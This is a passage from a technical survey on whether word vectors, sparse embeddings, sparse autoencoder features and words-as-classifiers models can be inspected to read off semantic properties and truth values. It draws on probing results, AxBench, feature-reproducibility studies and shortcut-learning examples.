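| WordNet | GloVe | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| WordNet | word2vec | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

No predicate had an exact readout in either set of vectors. The smallest error for any of them was 0.25.

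The last column is for a logistic regression, also tested on held-out words. AUC is the chance that a word with the property gets a higher score than a word without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Values of 0.95 and 0.96 show that the vectors contain a lot of information about these predicates. The errors can be close to 1 even so, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and most of the categories are small. If a category has 100 members among the 6,271 nouns and the AUC is 0.95, the average member ranks below about 310 non-members. A threshold low enough to include most members would let in many more non-members.

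More flexible readouts helped only a little. Quigley let the score pass through any function that never decreases, such as a sigmoid-like curve. This lowered the median held-out errors to between 0.77 and 0.86. A small neural network did slightly worse on the McRae norms and slightly better on WordNet, and its AUC was no higher than the logistic regression's.

Some predicates had much lower errors than the median. With the more flexible readout, the error for *musical instrument* fell to 0.16 with GloVe and 0.05 with word2vec. Birds, fruit, cities and countries had errors between 0.40 and 0.60. Categories generally had lower errors than other properties. In the McRae norms, the median held-out error of the original readout was 0.65 (GloVe) and 0.71 (word2vec) for categories, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for attributes. Quigley notes that Rubinstein and colleagues had found the same difference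 in 2015.

Colour and size were the hardest attributes. The colour result agrees with Sommerauer and Fokkens's findings, but Grand and colleagues had been able to order animals by size. Their task was different. People call a thing large by comparison with others of its kind, so it may be harder to find a single yes-or-no test for *large* that works across animals, tools and vehicles than to rank animals by size.

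### Separability and coin tosses

Quigley also checked whether each predicate is linearly separable when the readout can use all the words. All 76 McRae properties are, with both GloVe and word2vec. Taken alone, this would suggest that the vectors encode every property perfectly.

But almost any set of labels would have passed. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out what share of the possible true-or-false labellings of a set of points are linearly separable. For 532 points in 300 dimensions, with no special alignments among them, the share is about 99.9 per cent, the same as the chance of getting at most 300 heads in 531 tosses of a fair coin. If we labelled the 532 words "dangerous" or not at random, a probe could almost certainly separate the two groups.

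Quigley's controls confirm this, since random vectors also separate all the McRae properties. The errors on all words need the same caution. With GloVe, the median error for the norms was 0.51, but random vectors reach 0.66 because 300 dimensions can fit much of any pattern in 532 words. On held-out words, random vectors did worse than a constant, so the ordinary vectors' errors of 0.85 and 0.89, though higher than 0.51, are better evidence that these vectors contain something about the properties.

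With thousands of nouns, separability becomes informative. At most 300 heads in 6,270 tosses is practically impossible, so hardly any random labelling of the WordNet nouns would be separable. Nearly all of those labellings make about half the words true, however, and small categories are much easier to separate:

| Separable WordNet categories | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors | 159 of 171 | 136 of 143 |
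| Random vectors | 87 of 171 | 80 of 143 |
| Real vectors, categories too large for the random ones | 62 of 74 | 53 of 60 |

The random vectors never separated a category with more than 63 members. The real word vectors separated every category with up to 100 members and many larger ones, so they must contain information about those categories. *City* and *urban area* were separable in both sets of vectors, while *action*, *activity* and *content* were among the categories that were not separable.

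A category can also be predictable without being separable. With GloVe, *district* had one of the two lowest held-out errors of the WordNet categories, but it wasn't separable. A few words on the wrong side are enough to prevent separation, even when a readout predicts most of the others well.

### Putting the truth values in

Since 300 dimensions are enough, Quigley calculated the most variance (variation between words) that the original vectors could retain if they were rearranged to give every predicate an exact linear readout. For the McRae norms, the rearrangement reserves 77 of the 300 dimensions for the truth matrix and its constant row, then fills the other 223 with as much of the original vectors as possible. The new vectors would retain 99.2 per cent of the variance for GloVe and 98.5 per cent for word2vec. On WordNet, they would retain 82.5 and 79.5 per cent, respectively.

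Quigley also trained new vectors, with a program that tried both to preserve the original ones and to make the truth values readable. When only the truth values counted, the readouts became exact, apart from rounding errors, at every tested size that met the theoretical minimum. For the norms this meant 80 dimensions or more. When the program gave 90 per cent of the weight to the truth values and used 300 dimensions, the results were close to the calculated ones:

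| Truth matrix | Variance retained | Predicates with an error below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| McRae norms | 98.5 to 99.3% | all |
| WordNet | 82.8 to 86.7% | 75% |

So the number of dimensions doesn't explain why ordinary vectors lack exact readouts, and a vector can hold truth values without losing most of the information it got from text. But every word was used in training, and Quigley reports no held-out results for the new vectors. The experiment therefore shows that vectors can store a truth matrix that someone supplies, but not that they can extend it to new words. If *kouprey* isn't in the matrix, we can't tell from the experiment whether the readout for *mammal* would work for its vector. Quigley leaves this question open. Whether vectors could acquire exact readouts from text alone is also left open, though Quigley expects that they could not.

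An exact readout also reproduces any mistakes in the matrix. Quigley acknowledges that counting unlisted properties as false is an assumption. The norms don't list "dangerous" as a property of a hatchet, so vectors that correctly represented a hatchet as dangerous would score worse.

### Words for kinds

The columns of Quigley's truth matrices are words, most of which stand for kinds of thing. A readout of 1 for *alligator* and *dangerous* corresponds to the generic sentence "alligators are dangerous". We can't infer from it whether a particular alligator is dangerous, or whether the animal in front of us is an alligator.

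Treating a kind as one entity also removes distinctions. Not every horse has four legs, which Herbelot and Vecchi could express with *most*, but a matrix of 0s and 1s can only mark the property as true or false. Words with several senses cause a similar problem. *Bat* has one vector for the animal and the baseball bat, so Quigley's matrix combines the properties of both. For WordNet, Quigley used only nouns with a single sense, and the median AUC was 0.95. It was 0.89 in an earlier version that assigned each noun its first sense.

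Names are the exception. *Paris* usually refers to one particular city, so a probe that reads *city* from its vector tests whether a predicate is true of an individual. In principle, this could work for anything people write about by name. But as Emerson notes, most things in the world never appear in text, so a corpus provides no vector for them. To judge an apple that nobody has mentioned, a readout trained on word vectors would first need a vector for that apple in the same space as the words, while the *apple* classifier needs only the apple's features.

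## Can the dimensions of a vector space be made readable?

Probes do not make the individual numbers in a word vector any easier to read. Other researchers change the vectors so that a person can name what a single dimension stands for, either by making the vectors sparse or by asking people to supply the numbers. Similar methods now exist for the internal states of language models.

### Few numbers above zero

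When people list the properties of something, they mention a few that it has and hardly any that it lacks. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Pittsburgh, which someone might describe by its large bridges and erratic weather, but not by the absence of the Statue of Liberty. In a dense vector, by contrast, nearly every dimension has a positive or negative value for every word. This suggests that most of the numbers in a readable vector should be zero and none should be negative.

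Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied both constraints in 2012. Their method, Non-Negative Sparse Embeddings, approximates a table of co-occurrence counts as the product of two smaller tables, one of which contains the new word vectors. A word's value on each dimension must be zero or positive.

SPINE starts from finished GloVe or word2vec vectors and converts them with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. The 300 numbers x of a word vector go in, 1,000 units z in the middle layer respond, and 300 numbers x̂ come out:

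z = f(xW + b)

x̂ = zV + c

W and V are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and f sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. After training, the 1,000 values in z are the new word vector.

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible, subject to two penalties. The first applies to any unit whose average over all words is above 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by taking the same small value for every word, but then it would not distinguish between words. The second penalty therefore adds z(1 − z) for each unit's value z on each word, which pushes the values towards 0 or 1. For example, a unit that averages 0.5 over four words adds 0.25 per word if its value is always 0.5, but adds nothing if its value is 1 for two of the words and 0 for the other two.

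### Picking the odd word out

To measure whether people can read a dimension, Subramanian and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which other researchers had devised for topic models. They took the four words with the highest values on a dimension and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension that ranked high on some other one. Workers on a crowdsourcing site then had to pick out the intruder. Using the top words of one SPINE dimension, an item could look like this:

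*theorem, huts, mathematician, equations, mathematical*

The same intruder is much harder to spot among the top words of a dimension from the original GloVe vectors:

*robes, tito, huts, aviation, backward*

Three workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would find the intruder 20 per cent of the time. The comparison included an older method, sparse coding, which represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

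| Starting vectors | Measure | Original | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | intruder found | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| GloVe | all three workers agreed | 22% | 21% | 47% |
| word2vec | intruder found | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| word2vec | all three workers agreed | 18% | 28% | 48% |

Workers did little better than guessing on the original dimensions. Even so, at least two workers agreed on 76 per cent of the items for the original GloVe vectors, so a majority chose the same wrong word on more than half the items. People see patterns even in unreadable dimensions, which is a good reason to use a test with right answers instead of asking people whether a dimension makes sense.

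The new vectors were still useful. SPINE did better than GloVe on all six text classification tasks and better than word2vec on three. Agreement with human ratings on WordSim-353 fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. More dimensions made the vectors easier to read, but with 2,000 or more, results on other tasks became much worse. In the extreme case, each word would have its own dimension, and the vectors would be easy to read but contain no information about how words are related.

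Finding an intruder is easier than stating what a dimension stands for, because four words can belong together for many reasons. In the version made from word2vec, the strongest dimensions for *mathematics* include the one with *theorem* and *equations*, and another with *doctorate*, *professor* and *lecturer*. The second can be read as a topic, roughly "university life", but not as a property of mathematics. SPINE does separate some senses that a dense vector mixes. For *remote*, one dimension has *villages* and *huts* among its top words, and another has *button* and *click*.

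### Asking people for the numbers

The McRae norms, which supplied the properties for several of the probes, can also serve as vectors in which each property is a dimension and its value is the number of people who listed it. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) quotes part of the entry for *car*, where 18 people wrote that it has four wheels, 11 that it is expensive, 9 that it is fast and 9 that it is a vehicle. Each number has a clear meaning, but it measures how readily people think of the property rather than how many cars have it. Every car is a vehicle, but only half as many people listed this as listed the wheels.

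Properties such as "has wings" raise another difficulty, because *wing* is itself a word whose meaning needs explaining. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, looked for more basic dimensions. They chose 65 kinds of experience for which there is evidence of distinct systems in the brain, including colour, pain, music, duration and fear. People on a crowdsourcing site rated 535 words on each of them from 0 to 6, with an average of about 29 ratings per word. For example, they judged to what degree they thought of a thing as "having a characteristic or defining color". Some of the average ratings for two words are:

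| | Vision | Cognition | Benefit | Harm | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 5.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| *love* | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

These vectors cover abstract words, verbs and adjectives, which most feature norms leave out. But a rating measures how relevant a kind of experience is to a word, so it can omit the fact we want. A high colour rating for *tomato* would show that tomatoes have a typical colour, but not which colour. For temperature, Binder and colleagues asked separately about hot and cold and kept the higher rating, so *ice* and *fire* could get the same number.

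Collecting ratings is slow, so Chersoni and colleagues tried to predict them from text. For each word, they fitted a linear map from word vectors to the 65 ratings using all the other words, then used it to predict the held-out word's ratings. They then checked whether the word's real ratings were the closest match to the prediction, or among the ten closest, out of all 534 words in their data. The last column is the average rank correlation between real and predicted ratings for each kind of experience.

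| Vectors | Closest match | Ten closest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 18% | 58% | 0.69 |
| word2vec | 19% | 64% | 0.74 |
| word2vec with grammatical contexts | 23% | 74% | 0.77 |
| BERT, averaged over 1,000 sentences | 30% | 76% | 0.77 |
| Random vectors | 0% | 1% | −0.01 |

The random vectors show that the map did not succeed just by learning which ratings are usually high. Ratings for thinking, causes and social life were among the easiest to predict, while most of those for the senses, space and time were harder. Chersoni and colleagues attribute the poor predictions for the senses to the vectors being trained only on text. This explanation also fits the poor results of probes for colour.

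The map gives every word that has a vector a list of labelled numbers, but these numbers are predicted ratings. For these models, the map explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variance in the actual ratings, so a predicted 4 for "harm" is an estimate with considerable error. The map does not make the dense vectors themselves any easier to read.

### Classifiers on a network's activations

A language model computes a vector for each token at each layer. The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and a single activation is often high in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts must share dimensions. If so, a readable unit would be a direction in the space, or a weighted sum of many activations.

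Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, find a direction in a vector space for a concept that a person has chosen. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* illustrates the method with stripes. A researcher runs images with and without stripes through a network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the researcher can then use it to check whether the network detects stripes.

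Kennington and Schlangen compare concept activation vectors to their own word classifiers, and for images the two are nearly the same. The *giraffe* classifier in the photograph experiments also took activations from an image-recognition network as its input. But people used that classifier to learn about the object in the photograph, whereas they use a concept activation vector to learn about the network.

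The person who collected the examples names the concept, so the name applies to the classifier's output. The weights on the individual activations remain as unreadable as the weights on GoogLeNet's features. The method also finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained to find directions without being given any concepts. It has the same basic design as SPINE, but its input is a language model's activations, and its middle layer can have more than 100,000 units, called features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and penalises having many features active at once, so each feature tends to be active in only a few contexts.

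*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the features as "linear probes without known labels". In the autoencoders they studied, each feature computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and outputs the result if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is a classifier much like the one for *apple*, except that nobody has decided what it should classify. To find out what it does classify, researchers usually give another language model some passages in which the feature was active and ask it to write a label.

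### Does a feature detect what its label describes?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested such labels on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each of four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from published lists of feature labels. A language model wrote passages that incorporated each concept, and passages on other subjects served as negative examples. The test set also had difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For the fruit *apple*, this could be a passage about the company.

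The detectors had to rank passages with the concept above passages without it. The table gives their AUC, where random guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives scores for steering, in which researchers try to make the model write about the concept, usually by changing its activations. A language model rated the steering results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
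| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The last row directly tests whether people can read the features. Each concept was the label of one feature, yet that feature ranked a passage with the concept above one without it only about 70 per cent of the time. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled passages to choose the best feature for the concept, the AUC rose to 0.917. So the autoencoder often had a feature that could detect the concept, but a different feature had the label. Wu and colleagues blame at least part of the poor result on the automatic labelling,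 which favours descriptions of single tokens over more abstract ones.

A program that only counted the words in a passage did about as well as the best autoencoder features, and not much worse than a probe with access to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues point out that such a program relies on statistical regularities in passages written by a language model. A high score in this test is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to anything beyond vocabulary.

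Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the steering results were unfair to autoencoders. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject, such as "baseball". A feature gets the tag "baseball" if it is active in most posts with that tag and in few others. A feature that is active in nearly all the baseball posts but also in many others may stand for something broader, such as sport. One that is active in only a few baseball posts and in no others may stand for something narrower.

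With these labels, steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights, but still worse than prompting. This suggests that bad labels were part of the problem. But Jørgensen and Hansen first removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in a dataset. Their result shows that some features have accurate names, but we can infer little from it about a feature picked at random.

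### The same data, different features

Counting the words near *cherry* in the same corpus always gives the same columns, but autoencoders trained on the same data do not reliably learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

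The features of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the weights that read the activations and once with the weights that reconstruct them. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the roughly 33,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. In a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

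The features that appeared only once were not all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the second autoencoder had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the first feature could exist. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

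Two studies from 2026 refine this result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and to predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. They also tended to lie in the same regions of the space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. Similarly, two maps can describe the same plane with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east.

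This makes the instability less worrying if we want to know which information matters to the model, but it doesn't help us name each number, because the names apply to the axes. We also can't judge whether an autoencoder's features are stable from its performance, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

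### An apple in a text and an apple on a table

Suppose an autoencoder has a stable feature accurately labelled "apple". When it is active, we learn that the language model is in a certain state while processing a piece of text. The word classifier for *apple* is instead used to determine whether a thing is an apple, though both calculations may be weighted sums with a threshold.

A good concept detector in the sense of AxBench should respond to both "That is an apple" and "That is not an apple", because both sentences are about apples, even though at most one of them is true of whatever the speaker is pointing at. The detector also cannot be applied to an apple on a table if nobody has described it, because there is no text to process.

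The state also depends on how much of the text the model has processed. Jørgensen and Hansen use the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". Most language models process text from left to right, so at the word *bar* the activations are identical in both sentences. No classifier using those activations could determine whether this bar serves drinks. Functional Distributional Semantics avoids this problem because its encoders use the whole sentence.

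A model's states may still contain information about the things a text describes, just as ordinary word vectors contain some information about alligators. To find it, a researcher would need labels for what is true of the thing described, and test cases where these differ from what the passage mentions.

### What passes the three tests

The table applies the three tests of inspection to each method.

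| Method | Readable parts | Logical rules | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE | Most dimensions, at least as topics | None | Which words are high on this dimension? |
| Feature norms | All | Only after a cut-off turns counts into truth values | Do people list this property for this kind of thing? |
| Binder's ratings | All | None | How relevant is this kind of experience to the word? |
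| Concept activation vectors | The output, but not the weights | *And*, *or* and *not*, applied to network states | Does this state look like the examples of the concept? |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some features, if their labels are right | The same, after a cut-off | Is this feature active here? |

Feature norms come closest to passing all three, once a cut-off such as Quigley's turns them into a truth matrix. But they cover only a few hundred words, because people had to supply every entry.

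Logical rules have a narrower use in the two methods that work on activations. If one classifier detects stripes and another detects horses, requiring both identifies states that resemble the examples of both concepts. This doesn't show that one thing is both striped and a horse, since a passage about a horse under a striped awning could satisfy both classifiers.

Comparing features to see which is more general can also give the wrong answer. Paulo and Belrose cite an example that Chanin and colleagues found in 2024. An autoencoder may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word *lion*. On *lion*, the specific feature can be active while the general one stays off. The penalty on active features encourages this, because it is lower when one feature reconstructs the activations alone than when two are active. If the same thing happened with *apple* and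 *food*, the food feature would be inactive in passages about apples, and someone comparing the two features would wrongly conclude that apples are not food.

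## What does inspecting a word classifier show, and what does it leave hidden?

The classifier for *apple* computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability. Word2vec does the same with two words, so critics can ask whether a word classifier is just a word vector described differently. They can also object that its features have no names, that its truth values have no fixed scale, and that it may give right answers for bad reasons. Some of these objections weaken the case for classifiers, while others dispute a claim that advocates of classifiers never made.

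### The same formula in word2vec

Word2vec's usual training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, mixes real pairs of neighbouring words from the corpus with random pairs. Suppose the odds that a pair is real (the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it isn't) are e^(w·c), where w and c are the two words' vectors. Then the probability that the pair is real is e^(w·c) / (1 + e^(w·c)), which is written σ(w·c). *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) derives the same formula.

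We can derive a semantic function in the same way. Suppose that each active unit i of a pixie multiplies the odds that a word is true by e^(vᵢ). The odds are then e^(v·x), and the probability of truth is σ(v·x). The algebra is identical, but the symbols stand for different things:

| | Word2vec | Functional Distributional Semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | σ(w·c) | σ(v·x) |
| First list of numbers | one word | one word |
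| Second list of numbers | another word | one entity |
| Result | probability that the pair came from the corpus | probability that the word is true of the entity |
| Right answers in the training data | yes | no |

*Apricot* and *jam* show the difference. *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA* (2017) gives the proportion that σ(w·c) is fitted to:

P(w, c) / (P(w, c) + k P(w) P(c))

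If there are k random pairs for each real one, and *apricot* and *jam* occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict, the proportion of *apricot* and *jam* pairs that are real is 20/(20 + k). This is 0.8 when k is 5 and 0.5 when k is 20, and neither value is the probability that an apricot is jam.

The best reply to the sceptic is therefore that x stands for a thing, but a model that learns only from text has to compute x from words. In the better of the two versions that Lo and colleagues trained in 2023, the average pixie is a linear function of the average of the sentence's word embeddings. Substituting that function into the classifier removes the pixie from the calculation. The score of *telescope* for "device that an astronomer uses" becomes an average of three numbers, one each for *telescope* with *device*, with *use* and with *astronomer*, plus a constant. The program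 then only scales the result to allow for uncertainty. Some versions of word2vec do much the same calculation when they predict a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, but they don't record who did what.

For this question, the pixie adds an interpretation but no new arithmetic. It matters more if it can come from something other than a sentence. Lo and colleagues stress that the framework doesn't prescribe how to obtain pixies, and *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data* takes them from photographs. But nobody can yet give a photograph's pixie to a classifier trained on text because, as Lo and colleagues explain, the two kinds of model had incompatible feature spaces.

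### The *apple* classifier without its labels

Removing the feature names from the small world of apples, ball and carrot left every score unchanged but hid the problem with oranges. If we also shuffle the columns, the three classifiers become:

| | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *apple* | 6 | 4 | 1 | −8 |
| *food* | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| *red* | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The scores still don't change, as long as we shuffle the features of the things in the same way. In a full model we would also need to reorder the world model's weights and the encoder's outputs. We couldn't recover the original order by measuring the model's behaviour, so we can't learn what a unit stands for from its position.

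The table is still partly readable because its words are labelled, though its units aren't. *Food* depends only on unit 1 and *red* only on unit 3, so an apple must have whatever makes things food, and being red helps slightly. It also needs unit 2, which neither of the other words uses. We can't tell from the table that unit 2 represents roundness, though with a larger vocabulary we might find a word such as *ball* that depends mainly on it. But in a model with 1,000 units and 88,526 words, nothing ensures that any unit matches a single word.

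Models with real-valued pixies have a further problem, because we can mix their features as well as reorder them. Suppose we replace "round" and "red" with their sum and their difference:

| | round + red | round − red | edible | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *apple* | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 | −8 |
| *food* | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| *red* | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The green apple now has the features (1, 1, 1), and its sum for *apple* is 2.5 + 1.5 + 6 − 8 = 2, as before, but no column stands for redness any more. Likewise, we could rotate the space of 300-number pixies in the 2023 model and adjust the weights to match without changing any truth value. Sparse binary pixies are better in this respect because a rotation would generally produce numbers other than 0 and 1. Their units are therefore definite, though still unnamed.

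Quigley proves a similar result for vector systems that follow logic exactly. We can replace the entity vectors with any others that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the rest) and still calculate every predicate. Giving each entity its own dimension is convenient but not necessary. Logical behaviour therefore barely constrains what the individual numbers mean.

Emerson compares his latent features to those of skip-gram. The objection about names is correct, but it counts against classifiers only if someone claims their features are readable.

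### Truth values without a fixed scale

Advocates do claim that the outputs are truth values, so an objection about those outputs is more serious. Functional Distributional Semantics originally learned from which word a speaker chose, and in the model that choice depends only on the ratio between the words' truth values:

| Truth of *picture* | Truth of *photograph* | Chance of saying "picture" | Chance of saying "photograph" |
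|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.0009 | 0.0006 | 60% | 40% |

In the first row both words are probably true of the thing, and in the last both are almost certainly false. A corpus of word choices can't distinguish the rows. The sigmoid doesn't prevent the problem either. For very negative sums, σ(z) is almost equal to e^z, so subtracting the same amount from every word's sum shrinks all the truth values by nearly the same factor. Emerson recognised that this "would damage the logical interpretation of the model" and added a term to prevent it. In the form that Liu and Emerson tested on images, training maximises:

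log(tᵣ(x) / Σ tᵣ′(x)) + α log tᵣ(x)

Here r is the word the speaker used, and α, which Liu and Emerson set to 0.5, controls the strength of the new term. When the speaker says "picture", the first row of the table scores −0.56 and the second −1.71, so training now favors the higher truth values.

The term rewards high values for words that speakers use, but it supplies no evidence about the words they don't use. A simplified case shows the consequence. Suppose people call dogs "dog" nine times in ten and "animal" the rest of the time, and the classifiers are free to take any values. For α above zero, the best value for *dog* is 1. The best value a for *animal* then satisfies a = 0.1 × (1 + α) × (1 + a), up to a maximum of 1:

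| α | *dog* is true of a dog | *animal* is true of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | one ninth of the value for *dog* |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both words are true of every dog. Emerson and Copestake suggest that anyone who wants ordinary logic could count a word as true when its probability is above 0.5. With this cut-off, *animal* is false of dogs in the rows for α = 0.5, 1 and 2, and true in the row for α = 4. We can't determine from the corpus which α is right. Liu and Emerson suspected that their setting had over-corrected the problem. Lo and colleagues later found that training with this kind of term was unstable and required careful tuning.

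Their 2023 replacement, which contrasts each observed word with 32 random ones, removes the collapse towards zero but leaves the scale dependent on a setting. For a fixed pixie x and classifiers free to take any values, the best truth value for a word r is approximately:

P(r | x) / (P(r | x) + K P(r))

P(r | x) is how often speakers choose the word for that kind of thing, P(r) is how often they use it overall, and K is the number of random words. The formula is the same proportion as in word2vec, with a pixie in place of the neighbouring word. If "animal" is 100 times as common in descriptions of dogs as in text generally, its truth value for a dog is 100/(100 + K), which is 0.76 when K is 32 and 0.33 when K is 200.

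*Object* does much worse. If speakers use it no more often for dogs than for anything else, its value with 32 random words is 1/33, or 0.03, although every dog is an object. This may help explain why the classifiers trained on Wikipedia didn't reliably make general words more general.

Word2vec could collapse in the opposite direction. Goldberg and Levy point out that if it trained only on real pairs, it could give every pair a probability near 1 by making all the vectors alike and long. Adding random pairs prevents this, but the resulting numbers then depend on how many random pairs the program draws. That dependence matters for a word classifier, because its outputs are interpreted as truth values, while word2vec's are not. One could set the classifier's scale by asking people whether some words are true of some things, including words they would not have chosen themselves. Until someone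 does this, the order of a classifier's truth values is better evidence than their size.

### Creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys

Another objection applies even when truth values are perfectly scaled. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may be true of exactly the same creatures, yet they differ in meaning. If the meaning of a phrase were its extension, the set of things it is true of, the two phrases would mean the same.

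A classifier can represent the difference, because its domain is wider than the set of actual creatures. Emerson and Copestake describe the space of pixies as containing the features of possible individuals. Suppose one classifier has a weight of 6 on "heart", the other has a weight of 6 on "kidneys", and both have a bias of −3:

| | heart | kidneys | creature with a heart | creature with kidneys |
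|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual creature | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| actual creature | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| imaginary creature | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The two classifiers agree about everything that exists in this example and disagree about something that doesn't.

Training might not find these weights. If every example has both organs or neither, a weight of 3 on each feature fits the data equally well. Training that penalises large weights would produce that solution for both phrases. Both classifiers would then give the imaginary creature 0.5, so they would not capture the difference in meaning. Text can help, since people write about hearts and kidneys in different contexts. But word vectors are built from the same kind of evidence, so it gives classifiers no advantage over them.

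Some pairs of phrases apply to exactly the same things, even imaginary ones. In ordinary geometry, every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles and vice versa, but a classifier for one phrase could measure sides while a classifier for the other measured angles. The words-as-classifiers model can accommodate this difference because *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* includes the classifier's weights in a word's intension.

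Conversely, a classifier cannot give different truth values to two individuals that share a pixie. No choice of weights would make *apple* true of the green apple but not of the orange. The same applies to events in Liu and Emerson's model, which represents each event by the features of the whole image. If a photograph shows a cup on a desk and a lamp above it, both relations get the same event pixie. The classifier for *on* must then give them the same truth value if that pixie is its only input. This limitation comes from the features, so reading the weights for *on* would not reveal it.

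### A wolf detector that responded to snow

A classifier can also give correct answers by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the thing it is supposed to recognise. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a classifier in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. It was a logistic regression that distinguished wolves from huskies using features from an image-recognition network, the same design as the word classifiers for photographs. In the 20 training images, all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. The classifier then labelled new photographs "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

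They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Afterwards the students saw the same images with the parts that had most influenced each prediction marked:

| | Before seeing the marked parts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a likely cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

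The students learned what was wrong from the marked images and not from the weights, because the weights were on unnamed features. If one of the features had been named "snow", a large weight on it in the classifier for *wolf* would have revealed the problem at once.

Logical structure would not have revealed that the *wolf* classifier was responding to snow. If *wolf* is true of animals in snow and *animal* is true of all animals, then "every wolf is an animal" comes out true. So does "some wolf is not a husky", as long as some animal in snow is not a husky. The rules of logic work correctly on a word's extension even when that extension belongs to a different concept.

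Models of text take shortcuts too. Emerson's survey discusses tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On one such test, SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that a program could score 67 per cent by reading only the second sentence, compared with 34 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Lo and colleagues, like Emerson before them, hid words at random during training to keep their encoder from taking a shortcut.

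The best defence of classifiers here is that we can ask them well-defined questions. To check whether the *wolf* classifier uses snow as a shortcut, we can apply it to a husky in snow, knowing that "yes" would be a mistake. A cosine of 0.6 between *wolf* and *snow* wouldn't be a mistake, since the two words do occur in the same texts. The classifier test still depends on someone thinking to check for snow.

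### True according to whom?

Even when a classifier uses no shortcuts, its answer is a fact about the model. Emerson and Copestake define truth values by speakers' judgements, so a perfect classifier for *vegetable* would accept tomatoes if most speakers do, even if botanists disagree. This is reasonable for a theory of word meaning, but it means the output is not a finding about tomatoes.

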